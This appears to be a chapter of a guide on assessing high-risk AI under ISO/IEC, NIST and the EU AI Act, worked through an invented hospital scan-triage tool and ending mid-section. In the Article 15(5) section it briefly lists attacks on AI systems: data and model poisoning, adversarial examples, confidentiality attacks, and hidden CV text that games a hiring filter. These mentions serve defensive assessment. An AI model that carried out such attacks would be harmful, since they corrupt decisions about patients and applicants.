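At the first hospital, tool B found 95 of the 100 urgent scans. Suppose a second hospital of the same size also reads 15 urgent scans too late each year without the tool. It tests tool B on images from another make of scanner, and the tool misses 20 urgent scans. If staff rely on the tool's ranking and read every missed scan too late, the second hospital is worse off with the tool, because it reads 20 urgent scans too late each year instead of 15.

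The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce a gap as large as 5 against 20 less than once in 200 such comparisons. It is less certain that the tool is worse than the old queue, because the 95% confidence interval for the 20 misses runs from about 13 to 29, which includes 15.

### The definitions of robustness

ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under "any circumstances". TS 5723, published the same year, has "a variety of circumstances" instead. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 also reproduce the "any" version from TR 24029-1, a report on neural networks. According to a note there, the report deals mainly with changes in the input data, but the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure.

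No system meets the "any" version if it is read literally, because no tool can rank scans during a power cut. Even a definition limited to images would be untestable, because ten conditions with five settings each, such as radiation dose or the patient's position, already give almost ten million combinations. The wording in TS 5723 is instead too easy to satisfy. Two scanners are arguably "a variety", so a maker could pass by choosing two that its tool handles well.

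Both versions concern the change in performance, not its level. Tool A found only 70 urgent scans at the first hospital. If it also finds 70 at the second, it is robust because it has maintained its performance. Tool B finds 80 at the second hospital but is not robust, because its performance dropped. An assessor should therefore report the result under each condition as well as the drop between them.

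NIST also calls robustness "generalizability" and extends the goal to uses that nobody anticipated. It adds to the TS 5723 definition that a system should minimise harm in an unexpected setting, which makes part of safety part of robustness. Maintaining performance and minimising harm can require different behaviour. If tool B had recognised the unfamiliar scanner and left its images in order of arrival, it would have flagged none of the 100 urgent scans. Its performance would have fallen sharply under both ISO/IEC definitions, but the hospital would have had its usual 15 late readings instead of 20.

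### Stating a range and sampling it

In practice, an assessor replaces "any circumstances" with a stated range of conditions and tests a sample from it. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) divides the task into two questions, robustness *of what* (which aspect of performance must hold up) and robustness *to what* (which disturbances it must withstand). The relevant disturbances depend on the use case, the data and the model.

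Testers can easily forget to specify which performance measure should stay stable. Suppose tool B raises 295 false alarms at the first hospital and 280 at the second. Including missed cases, it makes 300 errors at each, so its statistical accuracy is 97.0% at both. A maker that tracked only accuracy would report a perfectly robust tool, even though recall had fallen from 95% to 80%.

The range that answers the "to what" question might cover twelve scanner models, adults of all ages, and moderate movement during the scan. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a draft standard on statistical methods, supports sampling from such a range because sampling can explore the possible inputs widely.

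A simple random sample can still hide a failure on one scanner model. If a scanner model produces 5% of urgent scans, a sample of 300 will include only about 15 from it. Missing 6 of those 15 would raise the overall miss rate by only two percentage points. Taking a fixed number of urgent scans from each scanner model is safer. If the tool misses none of 60 urgent scans from one scanner model, the assessor can rule out a miss rate above about 5% on that model with 95% confidence. Doing this for twelve scanner models takes 720 urgent scans, more than the first hospital sees in seven years, so a maker will usually need images from several hospitals.

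Part 2 of the same ISO/IEC series covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of samples. A tester might prove that changing the brightness of a given scan by up to 1% never alters its ranking. Within such a narrow range, "any" can be literally true. But nobody can write an equation for every way a new scanner's images might differ, so formal methods would probably not have predicted the result at the second hospital.

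The maker has a lot of freedom in choosing the range. *Lost in Vagueness* warns that standards covering all sectors at once may leave too much room for arbitrary choices, and that standardisation struggles to keep up with the technology. According to DIN, the European standard on robustness, EN 18229-5, is as new a project as the one on accuracy. The standards bodies had first planned a joint part on both, which DIN lists as begun in May 2025. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a non-binding guide to robustness, which still refers to the joint part. Until the standard exists, an assessor has to justify the range case by case, and should check first whether it includes the equipment the buyer owns.

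### Reliability and safety

TS 5723 defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as "consistent intended behaviour and results", without mentioning time or conditions. An assessor who wants a measurable figure, such as failures per 1,000 hours, needs the TS 5723 definition.

Neither definition covers whether the required behaviour is a good idea. For example, a tool might be specified to rank scans by the volume of blood. A small bleed near the brainstem can kill, but the tool would rank it behind larger, less dangerous ones. If it did this every day for a year, exactly as specified, it would be reliable but unsafe. More testing against the specification would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the specification itself.

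The opposite case is a version of tool B that is unreliable by any normal standard but still reduces late readings. It breaks down one day in five, and each time it sounds an alarm and returns the queue to order of arrival. If the hospital would have 15 late readings a year without the tool and 5 with it always running, the expected number with this version is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7, provided that the staff notice the alarm and go back to checking the list themselves.

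A fault that leaves the tool running is often more dangerous than a breakdown everyone can see. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 24028 describes hardware faults that stop a unit as potentially benign, and those that produce "reasonable looking but incorrect" outputs as far more insidious. Radiation or electrical noise can cause the second kind by briefly changing the contents of a memory cell. The report also describes systems that function correctly but produce corrupted output because someone has fed them incorrect data. A count of breakdowns would miss both the incorrect outputs and the corrupted ones, so an assessor has to compare a sample of the tool's rankings with radiologists' findings while the tool is in use.

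### Resilience and graceful degradation

In ISO/IEC 22989, *resilience* is the ability to recover operational condition quickly after an incident. NIST describes it more broadly. A system can be resilient if it withstands unexpected events or changes in its environment, or if it maintains its functions and degrades "safely and gracefully" when necessary.

Suppose a server fault leaves the tool with a quarter of its computing power. A tool that degrades gracefully might go on ranking head scans from the emergency department, leave the rest in order of arrival and notify staff of the change. A badly designed one might analyse only every fourth image of each scan and produce a normal-looking list. If engineers repair the server within ten minutes, both tools are resilient under the ISO/IEC definition, which concerns only recovery. Only the first meets NIST's description, because the second might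 miss a bleed during those ten minutes.

The AI Act does not define resilience. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient both to errors and faults (paragraph 4) and to attacks (paragraph 5), so an assessor who finds a claim of "resilience" in a maker's documents should ask which meaning is intended.

### Errors, faults and feedback loops in Article 15(4)

Earlier EU texts covered robustness under the heading "technical robustness and safety", but the Act sets separate requirements for it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes robustness, which concerns unintentional disturbances, from cybersecurity, which concerns attacks. On this reading, Article 15(4) contains the robustness requirement for high-risk systems and Article 15(5) contains the cybersecurity requirement.

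Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those that come from its interaction with people or other systems. The maker must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The maker may use redundancy, such as a backup server or a fail-safe plan, to make the system robust, but the Act does not require it.

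If a system continues to learn after sale, its maker must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and address any loops that remain. The scan tool could easily create one if it kept learning and treated a scan as urgent only when a radiologist reported on it within an hour. Scans at the back of the queue wait longer than that. An urgent scan that the tool wrongly put last would therefore enter the training data as not urgent, making the tool more likely to repeat the mistake.

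Nolte and colleagues find several ambiguities in these provisions, including how much protection they require. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, whereas paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible. If a second server would cost €20,000 and prevent one hour of downtime a year, a maker could argue that the system is appropriately robust without it, but could hardly argue that adding it is impossible. The less strict reading seems more likely to prevail, because Article 8 lets makers take the system's intended purpose and the state of the art into account. A maker that rejects an affordable safeguard should still record why.

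The Act requires the *system* to be robust, but it is also unclear how this relates to the robustness of the *model*, the trained component inside it. If a model fails on images from an unfamiliar scanner, the system could still detect the scanner and leave those images unranked. A system could also lose a sound model's results on the way to the queue. Test results for the model alone, good or bad, are therefore incomplete evidence under Article 15.

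Feedback loops can also affect *offline* systems, which do not learn while in use. If the maker of the scan tool freezes it after sale but trains a new version each year on the hospital's records, the same loop can form, only more slowly. The rule's wording covers systems that "continue to learn", which a frozen tool does not. A cautious maker would still check for loops before each retraining, because the general duty on errors still applies and patients face the same danger.

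### The result at the second hospital

Nolte and colleagues give a new X-ray machine as an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Tool B's result fits this description. Nobody attacked the tool, so under their reading of the Act it is a matter of robustness and not cybersecurity. The frameworks still differ on whether it is a failure, and of what:

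| Framework | Robustness | Validity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Failure under 22989; under TS 5723, only if the "variety" includes the new scanners | Failure if the intended use includes them | Unsafe under TS 5723 if the defined conditions include them; unsafe under Guide 51 if the extra risk is not tolerable |
| NIST | Failure, both because performance fell and because the tool did nothing to limit the harm | Failure, since NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable" | Short of the aim if the defined conditions include them |
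| AI Act | Probable breach of Article 15 if the maker sold the tool for these scanners | No separate requirement; part of accuracy for the intended purpose | Depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable under Article 9 |

Tool B may be reliable despite this result. It performs as required under the given conditions if it gives the same ranking each time it receives the same scan and its maker specified only the first hospital's scanners.

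As with the blurred scans, most of the entries depend on the conditions the maker set. If the instructions list the supported scanners and the second hospital's scanners are not on the list, the maker has a good defence on validity. Its defence on risk is weaker, because it can foresee that a hospital will connect the tool to whatever scanner it owns. If the instructions state only "95% of urgent scans found", the maker has little defence on either point.

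The robustness failure and the safety failure also differ in size. If radiologists at the second hospital read unflagged scans as promptly as they do now, only about 3 of the 20 missed scans will be read late. The hospital would then have fewer late readings than before, even though recall had dropped by the same 15 percentage points. An assessment should therefore report the drop in recall separately from the number of late readings. The drop in recall is a reason for the maker to test or retrain the tool on the new scanners, while the hospital can use the number of late readings to decide whether to switch the tool off in the meantime.

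### Attacks under Article 15(5)

Good results in a robustness test are weak evidence of security, even when the test alters inputs in much the same way as an attack would. Random sampling can miss rare errors that an attacker can search for. Suppose the tool misjudges one in 100,000 slightly altered images. A test of a few thousand random images will probably find no error, and the fault hardly matters in ordinary use. But an attacker can keep altering an image until the tool misjudges it.

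The definitions of security also differ. TR 24028 defines it as the degree to which a system protects information so that people and other systems have only the access they are authorised to have. This definition fits an attack with a doctored scan badly, because a person who submits the scan through the normal channel gains no unauthorised access. The same report nevertheless lists adversarial attacks among the security threats specific to AI. NIST describes a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it names doctored inputs as a common concern. In the NIST framework, security includes resilience but also covers ways to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks.

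Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it must include measures against five AI-specific problems:

| Problem | Example for the scan tool |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds mislabelled scans to the training data, so that the tool learns to ignore one type of bleed |
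| Model poisoning | The maker builds on a ready-made model that an outsider has tampered with |
| Adversarial examples | A change too faint for a radiologist to see makes the tool rank an urgent scan last |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider sends the tool many queries and reconstructs patients' data from the answers |
| Model flaws | Unclear from the text of the Act |

Nolte and colleagues also find the term "model flaws" ambiguous. The Act includes it in a list of attacks, but a flaw is not an attack. If the term covered every weakness in a model, paragraph 5 would cover most of what paragraph 4 covers. CEN/CENELEC offer a sensible solution in prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity from May 2026. Its introduction refers to the "exploitation of model flaws", which limits the term to weaknesses that an attacker uses.

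The role of organisational measures is also uncertain. Paragraph 4 expressly requires them, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The draft standard puts its recommended organisational controls in an informative annex, which suggests that it does not treat them as part of the legal requirement. Leaving them out would still be unwise, because technical measures such as encryption do little good if many people share a password.

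prEN 18282 sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems. It also has requirements for testing, including what the tester assumes the attacker knows. That assumption can decide the result, because an attacker with a copy of the model can search it for weaknesses for as long as they like, while one who sees only the order of the queue has far less information. A report that a tool "resisted adversarial attacks" therefore means little unless it states this assumption.

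Some cases fall between the two paragraphs. Suppose doctors discover that the tool moves a scan forward if the request form mentions a severe headache, and they start reporting severe headaches for patients who have none. The doctors are manipulating the tool, but as authorised users they are not "unauthorised third parties". Article 15(4) probably covers the problem as an error arising from interaction with people. The difficulty doesn't arise under the NIST framework, because its concept of resilience includes unexpected use, abuse and misuse as well as hostile attacks. While the cause of a wrong ranking is unknown, an assessor should consider both error and attack, since dust on a detector and a deliberate alteration could leave the same mark on an image.

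### The Cyber Resilience Act and Article 42(3)

A maker may be able to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with another law. In July 2026 the European Union added Article 42(3) to the AI Act. This paragraph covers high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for software and hardware that connect to a device or network. If such a system fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. According to the recitals, the new paragraph repeats an existing rule to make it more visible.

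Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act sets three conditions. The product must meet the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet those in Part II. The manufacturer must also demonstrate in its EU declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

Annex I alone may not ensure protection against AI-specific attacks. It covers access control, encryption and security updates, among other things, but does not name data poisoning or adversarial examples. A recruitment program could meet all of these requirements and still rank an applicant first because the CV contains hidden text, since this trick works without breaking into the program or changing its stored data. The ban on selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" might apply if the maker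 knew of the trick, but it would not oblige the maker to look for undiscovered ones.

Other parts of the law fill most of this gap. A recital states that the maker's risk assessment should take data poisoning and adversarial attacks into account, as does the EU AI Act's *Recital 77*. The third condition is more important because it is binding. A maker that has ignored hidden text cannot truthfully declare that it has reached the level required by Article 15, which expressly includes adversarial examples. Article 42(3) therefore covers AI-specific attacks, but only because the maker has to deal with them anyway. Its benefit is that the maker can use one set of evidence for both laws. An assessor who receives such a declaration should ask for the adversarial tests behind it.

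According to CEN/CENELEC, the draft standard prEN 18282 covers security problems specific to AI and "not conventional cybersecurity". A maker that followed only the draft would therefore still need evidence on matters such as stolen passwords. Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act covers many of these matters.

Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act does not prove that an AI system is accurate or robust, because Article 12 of that act leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements unchanged. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for Annex III uses such as recruitment start to apply.

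The scan tool's maker probably cannot use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulations, which have their own rules on IT security. If the tool is a medical device, Article 42(3) does not apply, and the maker has to show directly that the tool meets Article 15(5).

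## Deciding when bias is a safety problem

At the first hospital, tool B misses 5 of the 100 urgent scans. Suppose 20 of the 100 urgent patients belong to one ethnic minority, and 4 of the 5 missed scans are theirs. If staff rely on the ranking and read every missed scan too late, the late readings per year are:

| | Minority patients | Other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 3 of 20 (15%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 15 |
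| Tool B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1 of 80 (1.25%) | 5 |

The tool prevents ten late readings a year, but minority patients do slightly worse than before and far worse than other patients. An assessor who looks only at the overall recall of 95% will miss both problems.

### Definitions of bias and fairness

ISO/IEC 22989 defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. According to a note, treatment can be any kind of action, including a perception, a prediction or a decision. The definition is neutral, so it covers tool B's preference for urgent scans, which the hospital wants. It also covers the tool's poorer results on the second hospital's scanners, because it includes objects. An assessor who finds bias in this sense still has to show that it hurts someone before treating it as a safety problem.

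The older report TR 24028 called bias "favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others", which sounds accusatory. The neutral wording comes from TR 24027, a 2021 report on bias in AI systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 also lists a third definition, from the testing report TR 29119-11, which defines bias as the distance between a model's prediction and a "desired fair prediction". Measuring bias this way requires someone to decide first what the fair prediction is. That is easy for a scan that shows a bleed, which is plainly "urgent", but people may disagree about a job applicant.

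Neither the list in TS 5723 nor the twelve example characteristics in 22989's definition of trustworthiness include fairness. SC 42's working page, which compares about forty terms, has a row for bias but none for fairness. A hospital can still add fairness as a verifiable expectation, for instance by requiring that the share of urgent scans read late differ by no more than two percentage points between groups.

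NIST makes "fair – with harmful bias managed" a characteristic of its own. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, none of which requires prejudice or an intention to discriminate:

- *Systemic bias* comes from institutions and society. Minority patients might mostly arrive through a clinic that owns an old scanner.
- *Computational and statistical bias* often comes from unrepresentative samples. The maker might have trained the tool on very few scans from the minority.
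- *Human-cognitive bias* concerns how people use information from the system. Radiologists might trust a low rank and stop looking for urgent scans further down the list.

All three could contribute to the four late readings, and each needs a different remedy. More training data would help with the second but would not stop radiologists from relying too much on the ranking.

NIST also warns that reducing a system's harmful biases does not necessarily make it fair. For example, a system whose predictions are roughly balanced between groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. NIST offers no general test of fairness, because ideas of what is fair differ between cultures and may change with the application.

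The AI Act does not define fairness or bias. *It's complicated*, a 2025 paper on algorithmic fairness and EU non-discrimination rules, includes a table of the Act's articles that use fairness-related terms. The table lists more than twenty articles for fundamental rights but only two for discrimination, one of which is Article 10, on data. The 2026 amendments added a third article on discrimination, Article 4a.

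### Unequal treatment and unsafe treatment

Fairness and safety involve different comparisons. To judge fairness, an assessor compares the groups with each other. To judge safety under Guide 51, the assessor compares the risk with a tolerable level, and the existing process can help to set that level. Two more invented tools show that a system can pass one test and fail the other:

| | Minority patients read late | Other patients read late | Compared with no tool |
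|---|---|---|---|
| Tool B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1 of 80 (1.25%) | Unequal, and worse for the minority |
| Tool C | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 of 80 (1.25%) | Unequal, but better for both groups |
| Tool D | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | Equal, but worse for both groups |

Bias becomes a safety problem when it exposes somebody to too high a risk of injury. The size of the gap between groups is not enough to show whether it does. Tool C performs worse for the minority than for other patients, yet every group is safer than it was before. Tool D performs the same for both groups but is the most dangerous of the three. A maker could close the gap in tool B by making it miss more scans from other patients, but this would help no one.

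Guide 51 does not specify whether to average a risk over all patients or calculate it for each group. Suppose, as before, that one late reading in ten causes lasting injury. Tool B then lowers the average urgent patient's risk of such an injury from 1.5% to 0.5%, but raises a minority patient's risk from 1.5% to 2%. An assessor who reports only the average could say that the tool clearly improves safety, although it increases the risk for one patient in five. The assessor should therefore report both figures, and the hospital must then judge whether the minority's added risk is acceptable.

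The choice of metric can hide the problem as well. Suppose 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 scans come from the minority, and the tool flags 78 of these and 312 of the other 8,000, which is 3.9% of each group's scans. Researchers call these equal rates *demographic parity*, and a maker could present them as evidence of fairness. But the tool finds only 80% of the minority's urgent scans, compared with almost 99% of the others. The share of urgent scans missed in each group is more useful for a safety assessment, because missing an urgent scan endangers the patient.

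Whether the bias is a safety problem also depends on how staff use the tool. If radiologists read unflagged scans as promptly as they do today, only about 15% of the missed scans will be late. The minority would then have 0.6 late readings a year, compared with 3 without the tool, and other patients would have 0.15, compared with 12. A minority patient would still be 16 times as likely as another patient to wait too long, but the tool would make both safer. The bias would therefore be mainly a question of fairness in this hospital, but a danger to the minority in one where radiologists leave unflagged scans until later.

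Article 14 of the AI Act calls this reliance *automation bias*. It requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a gap in this protection. The maker of a system listed in Annex III can sometimes conclude that it is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, and the criteria for that decision do not account for automation bias. Article 14 then does not apply to the system. The scan tool's maker cannot use this exception if the tool is high-risk as a medical device.

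### Small groups

The example supports two claims about the minority, and the evidence for them is very different. The claim that the tool made things worse rests on a rise from 3 late readings to 4, in 20 patients each time. Three late readings are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and four with a rate from about 6% to 44%, so the extra one could easily be chance. To reliably detect a real rise from 15% to 20%, an assessor would need about 900 urgent minority patients with the tool and another 900 without it. At 20 a year, each group would take the hospital 45 years to collect.

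The evidence that the tool serves the minority worse than other patients is stronger. If ethnicity made no difference, at least four of the five late patients would belong to the minority only about 0.5% of the time. But this evidence is weaker if the assessor found the gap by searching through many groups. Someone who checks twenty groups of this size has roughly a one in ten chance of finding at least one such gap, even if the tool treats them all alike. An assessor should therefore decide which groups to compare before seeing the results, and record the number of comparisons.

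Four cases are few enough to examine individually. If all four scans came from the old scanner at one clinic, the tool may have a problem with that scanner and would probably miss other patients' scans from it too. If the scanners were ordinary but the bleeds were of a type rare in the training data, the maker needs more examples of that type. A small sample cannot give a precise rate, but it can help the assessor decide what to investigate. It also offers little reassurance, since a group with no late readings among 20 patients could still have a true rate of 14%.

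### A measured difference in pulse oximeters

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) found a group difference with physical consequences in a much simpler device, the pulse oximeter that hospitals clip to a patient's finger. It shines light through the finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. The researchers compared its readings with laboratory measurements of arterial blood taken within ten minutes. Their main data included 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients who received extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020.

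In 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%), the clip showed 92% to 96%, a range that would usually reassure a doctor, while the true figure was below 88%. The same happened in 99 of 2,778 measurements from white patients (3.6%). In a second set of data, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the shares were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients.

A patient with such a reading may not get the extra oxygen they need, so this bias is a safety problem as well as a fairness problem. The device was less accurate for Black patients by the ISO/IEC definition, because its estimates were further from the true values in the dangerous direction. The study is limited as evidence of harm because it counted misleading readings rather than injuries, and it covered only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test, who were probably sicker than most. But the same pattern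 appeared in two separate datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Pulse oximeters produce this error without AI, but an AI system that uses their readings could repeat it, even if its maker trained it on equal numbers of Black and white patients.

### The data rules in Article 10

The AI Act handles bias mainly through requirements on data. Under Article 10(2)(f), the maker of a high-risk system has to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to do any of the following:

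- affect people's health and safety
- harm fundamental rights
- lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits

Article 10(2)(g) then requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026), a paper on racial bias in medical language models, treats traceable mitigation as an important part of responsible development under these rules. This would support keeping a record that links each bias to the measure taken against it.

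Any one of the three grounds in point (f) is enough to require the maker to address a bias. Suppose the tool misses bleeds in very tall patients because their scans look slightly different. EU discrimination law does not cover height, but the maker still has to deal with the bias because it endangers these patients' health. An assessor who looks only for differences between legally protected groups would apply Article 10 too narrowly.

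Data sets must also be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. The European Commission's *Article 10* presents the consolidated text with a short summary that omits "sufficiently" and describes the data as "free of errors". The law requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The summary is not binding, so an assessor should quote the article itself.

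Representative data may not be enough to prevent bias. If 20% of the training scans come from the minority, that may match the proportion among the hospital's patients, but the tool still has four times as many examples from everyone else, so it may learn to recognise the minority's bleeds less well. Testing data can reveal this if the maker calculates the results for each group separately. Article 10 also does little to prevent bias that arises after sale, such as radiologists' reliance on the ranking. The duties on risk management and human oversight in Articles 9 and 14 cover that better.

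### Sensitive data and Article 4a

The maker cannot compare late readings by ethnicity without knowing which patients belong to which group. EU data protection law prohibits the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so makers can usually test for differences by age or sex more easily than by ethnicity.

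New Article 4a of the AI Act provides an exception for finding and correcting bias. It replaces Article 10(5), which the European Union deleted in July 2026. Makers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary for their duties under Article 10(2)(f) and (g), and only if they meet six conditions:

| Condition | For the maker of the scan tool |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | Show why artificial scans cannot reveal the difference |
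| Technical limits on re-use, with up-to-date security and pseudonymisation | Replace patients' names with codes |
| Strict, documented control of access | Let only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality see ethnicity data |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Do not share the data with a business partner |
| Deletion once the maker has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is first | Do not keep the data for unrelated projects |
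| Written reasons in the data protection records | Explain why the data was strictly necessary |

Article 4a also extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to makers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to have one of the effects listed in Article 10(2)(f). The recitals give the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. The article states that this extension creates no obligation to look for bias.

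The exception already applies, although the duty to examine data does not start until August 2028 for medical devices. Legislators made the exception apply early so that makers could prepare. The maker of a scan tool therefore cannot use the postponement as an excuse for not having begun testing.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the extension in principle but criticised the Commission's original proposal. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) acknowledges that using sensitive data creates risks for the people concerned, but argues that undetected bias may create a wider risk once a system is on the market. The proposal required only that the use of such data be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" when it fell outside the duties of makers of high-risk systems. The two bodies asked for strict necessity in all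 cases, and the final text includes it. They also wanted use outside the high-risk class limited to sufficiently serious risks. The legislators adopted this only in part. The article lists the relevant kinds of bias but sets no minimum severity.

Two of the conditions could make an assessor's work harder. An outside assessor who asks for the patient-level data may be one of the "other parties" who must not have access to it. Once the data is deleted, nobody can repeat the original comparison after a software update. The hospital could instead compare the groups itself and give the maker only the totals, such as 4 of 20 and 1 of 80. If those totals are enough to find the bias, the maker may not strictly need the patients' ethnicity at that stage. The maker should keep the totals, the method and the software version after deleting the personal data, but with groups this small it has to check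 that the totals do not identify anyone.

### The same figures in a hiring filter

Suppose a company receives 100 applications from qualified people, 20 of whom are from the same ethnic minority. From a group like this, its recruiters used to wrongly reject 3 of the 20 minority applicants and 12 of the other 80. An AI filter now wrongly rejects 4 of the 20 and 1 of the 80. These figures are the same as those for the scan tool, but the people affected lose a chance of a job rather than having a scan delayed.

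| Definition or rule | Scan tool | Hiring filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes, if the difference is systematic | Yes, if the difference is systematic |
| Safety in Guide 51 | Unsafe if the risk of injury is not tolerable | No safety harm |
| Safety in TS 5723 | Unsafe if the tool endangered a patient under the defined conditions | No safety harm |
| NIST framework | Harmful bias, and short of the safety aim | Harmful bias |
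| Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act | Bias likely to affect health, and possibly prohibited discrimination | Bias likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination |

Like the refused housing benefit, a wrongful rejection is not in itself a safety harm under the ISO/IEC definitions, so the filter could be safe and still discriminate. This makes little difference to the maker's data duties under the AI Act, because Article 10 will apply to both systems if they are high-risk.

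The scan tool's maker can argue in its defence that late readings have fallen from 15 to 5, which is relevant to safety even though it does not excuse the added danger to the minority. The corresponding fall in wrongful rejections is a much weaker defence for the hiring filter. EU equality law also prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A court would compare the minority's 20% with the other applicants' 1.25%, and the employer would have to show that the filter was an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, which would be difficult if a less discriminatory filter worked equally well.

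The scan tool's maker should prepare for the same argument, because the EU's ban on ethnic discrimination also covers health care. Showing that the tool is safe enough for every group would not rebut that argument. Tool C, for example, made both groups safer than before but still left minority patients eight times as likely as others to wait too long.

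## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Tool B helps the first hospital's patients overall, but not its minority patients, and makes results worse at the second hospital. Late readings across both hospitals fall from 30 to 25 a year, so a maker that published only the combined figure could claim an improvement. More testing would make these numbers more precise, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and for whom.

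### Who sets the threshold

The risk to judge is the *residual risk*, which remains after the maker has taken protective measures. Guide 51 ties the *tolerable* level to "the current values of society", but ISO/IEC also list other factors that can determine it, including the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and its cost-effectiveness.

There is no published figure for how many late scans are acceptable, so someone has to set one based on society's values. According to the guide, the committee that writes a standard may assess the risks of known hazards itself or leave this to the manufacturer.

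NIST leaves threshold values to "human judgment". It expects an organisation to assess a system in context, with advice from a broad set of interested parties, to decide whether to use it. NIST's roadmap for the framework still lists guidance on developing "reasonable risk tolerances" as work to be done. Two hospitals could therefore follow the framework carefully and set different limits for the same tool.

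Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the maker judges first, because it has to run the risk management system. A notified body or a national authority may later disagree.

### The steps of Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9* presents the consolidated text. It describes risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole life, with four steps:

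1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that show up in data collected after sale.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks.

For the scan tool, the first step should identify the danger of ranking an urgent scan too low. The second step should cover a hospital that connects an unsupported scanner. The third step would identify the 20 missed scans if the second hospital were already a customer.

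Paragraph 5 requires the maker to reduce the risks identified and evaluated in any of the steps. The maker must therefore act on risks from misuse, even though the fourth step refers only to risks identified in the first, which concerns intended use.

Paragraph 3 limits the exercise to risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. These include the tool's behaviour during a night-time shortage of radiologists, but not the shortage itself.

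Paragraph 5 also sets an order for the measures. The maker must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control those it cannot eliminate, and finally provide information and, where appropriate, training. Guide 51 has a similar order and explains that design measures are likely to keep working, whereas protective devices can fail and users may ignore instructions. The tool should therefore detect images from an unfamiliar scanner and leave them in order of arrival, because a warning in the manual would give weaker protection.

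If the maker had done everything feasible to reduce the risk and the second hospital still had 20 late readings, the maker would also have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. The judgement covers each hazard as well as the total. Ten minor faults that each cause one late reading a year might be acceptable separately but not together, and a hazard that is unacceptable on its own remains unacceptable even if the total is low.

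Under paragraph 8, the maker must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppose it decides in advance that no more than 10% of urgent scans may be late in any group or at any hospital. Tool B fails because 20% of urgent scans are late among the first hospital's minority patients, and 20% are late at the second hospital. If the maker chose its threshold after seeing these results, it could pick 20% and pass.

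### As low as reasonably practicable

Article 9 requires thresholds but contains no method for choosing them. One established method is to reduce a risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that a maker may generally refuse a further measure only if its burden is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. Some risk managers require a larger disproportion when the risk is greater.

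Suppose the first hospital values the prevention of a lasting injury at €500,000. One late reading in ten causes such an injury, so preventing a late reading is worth €50,000. The maker considers three further measures, one after the other, with these invented costs and effects:

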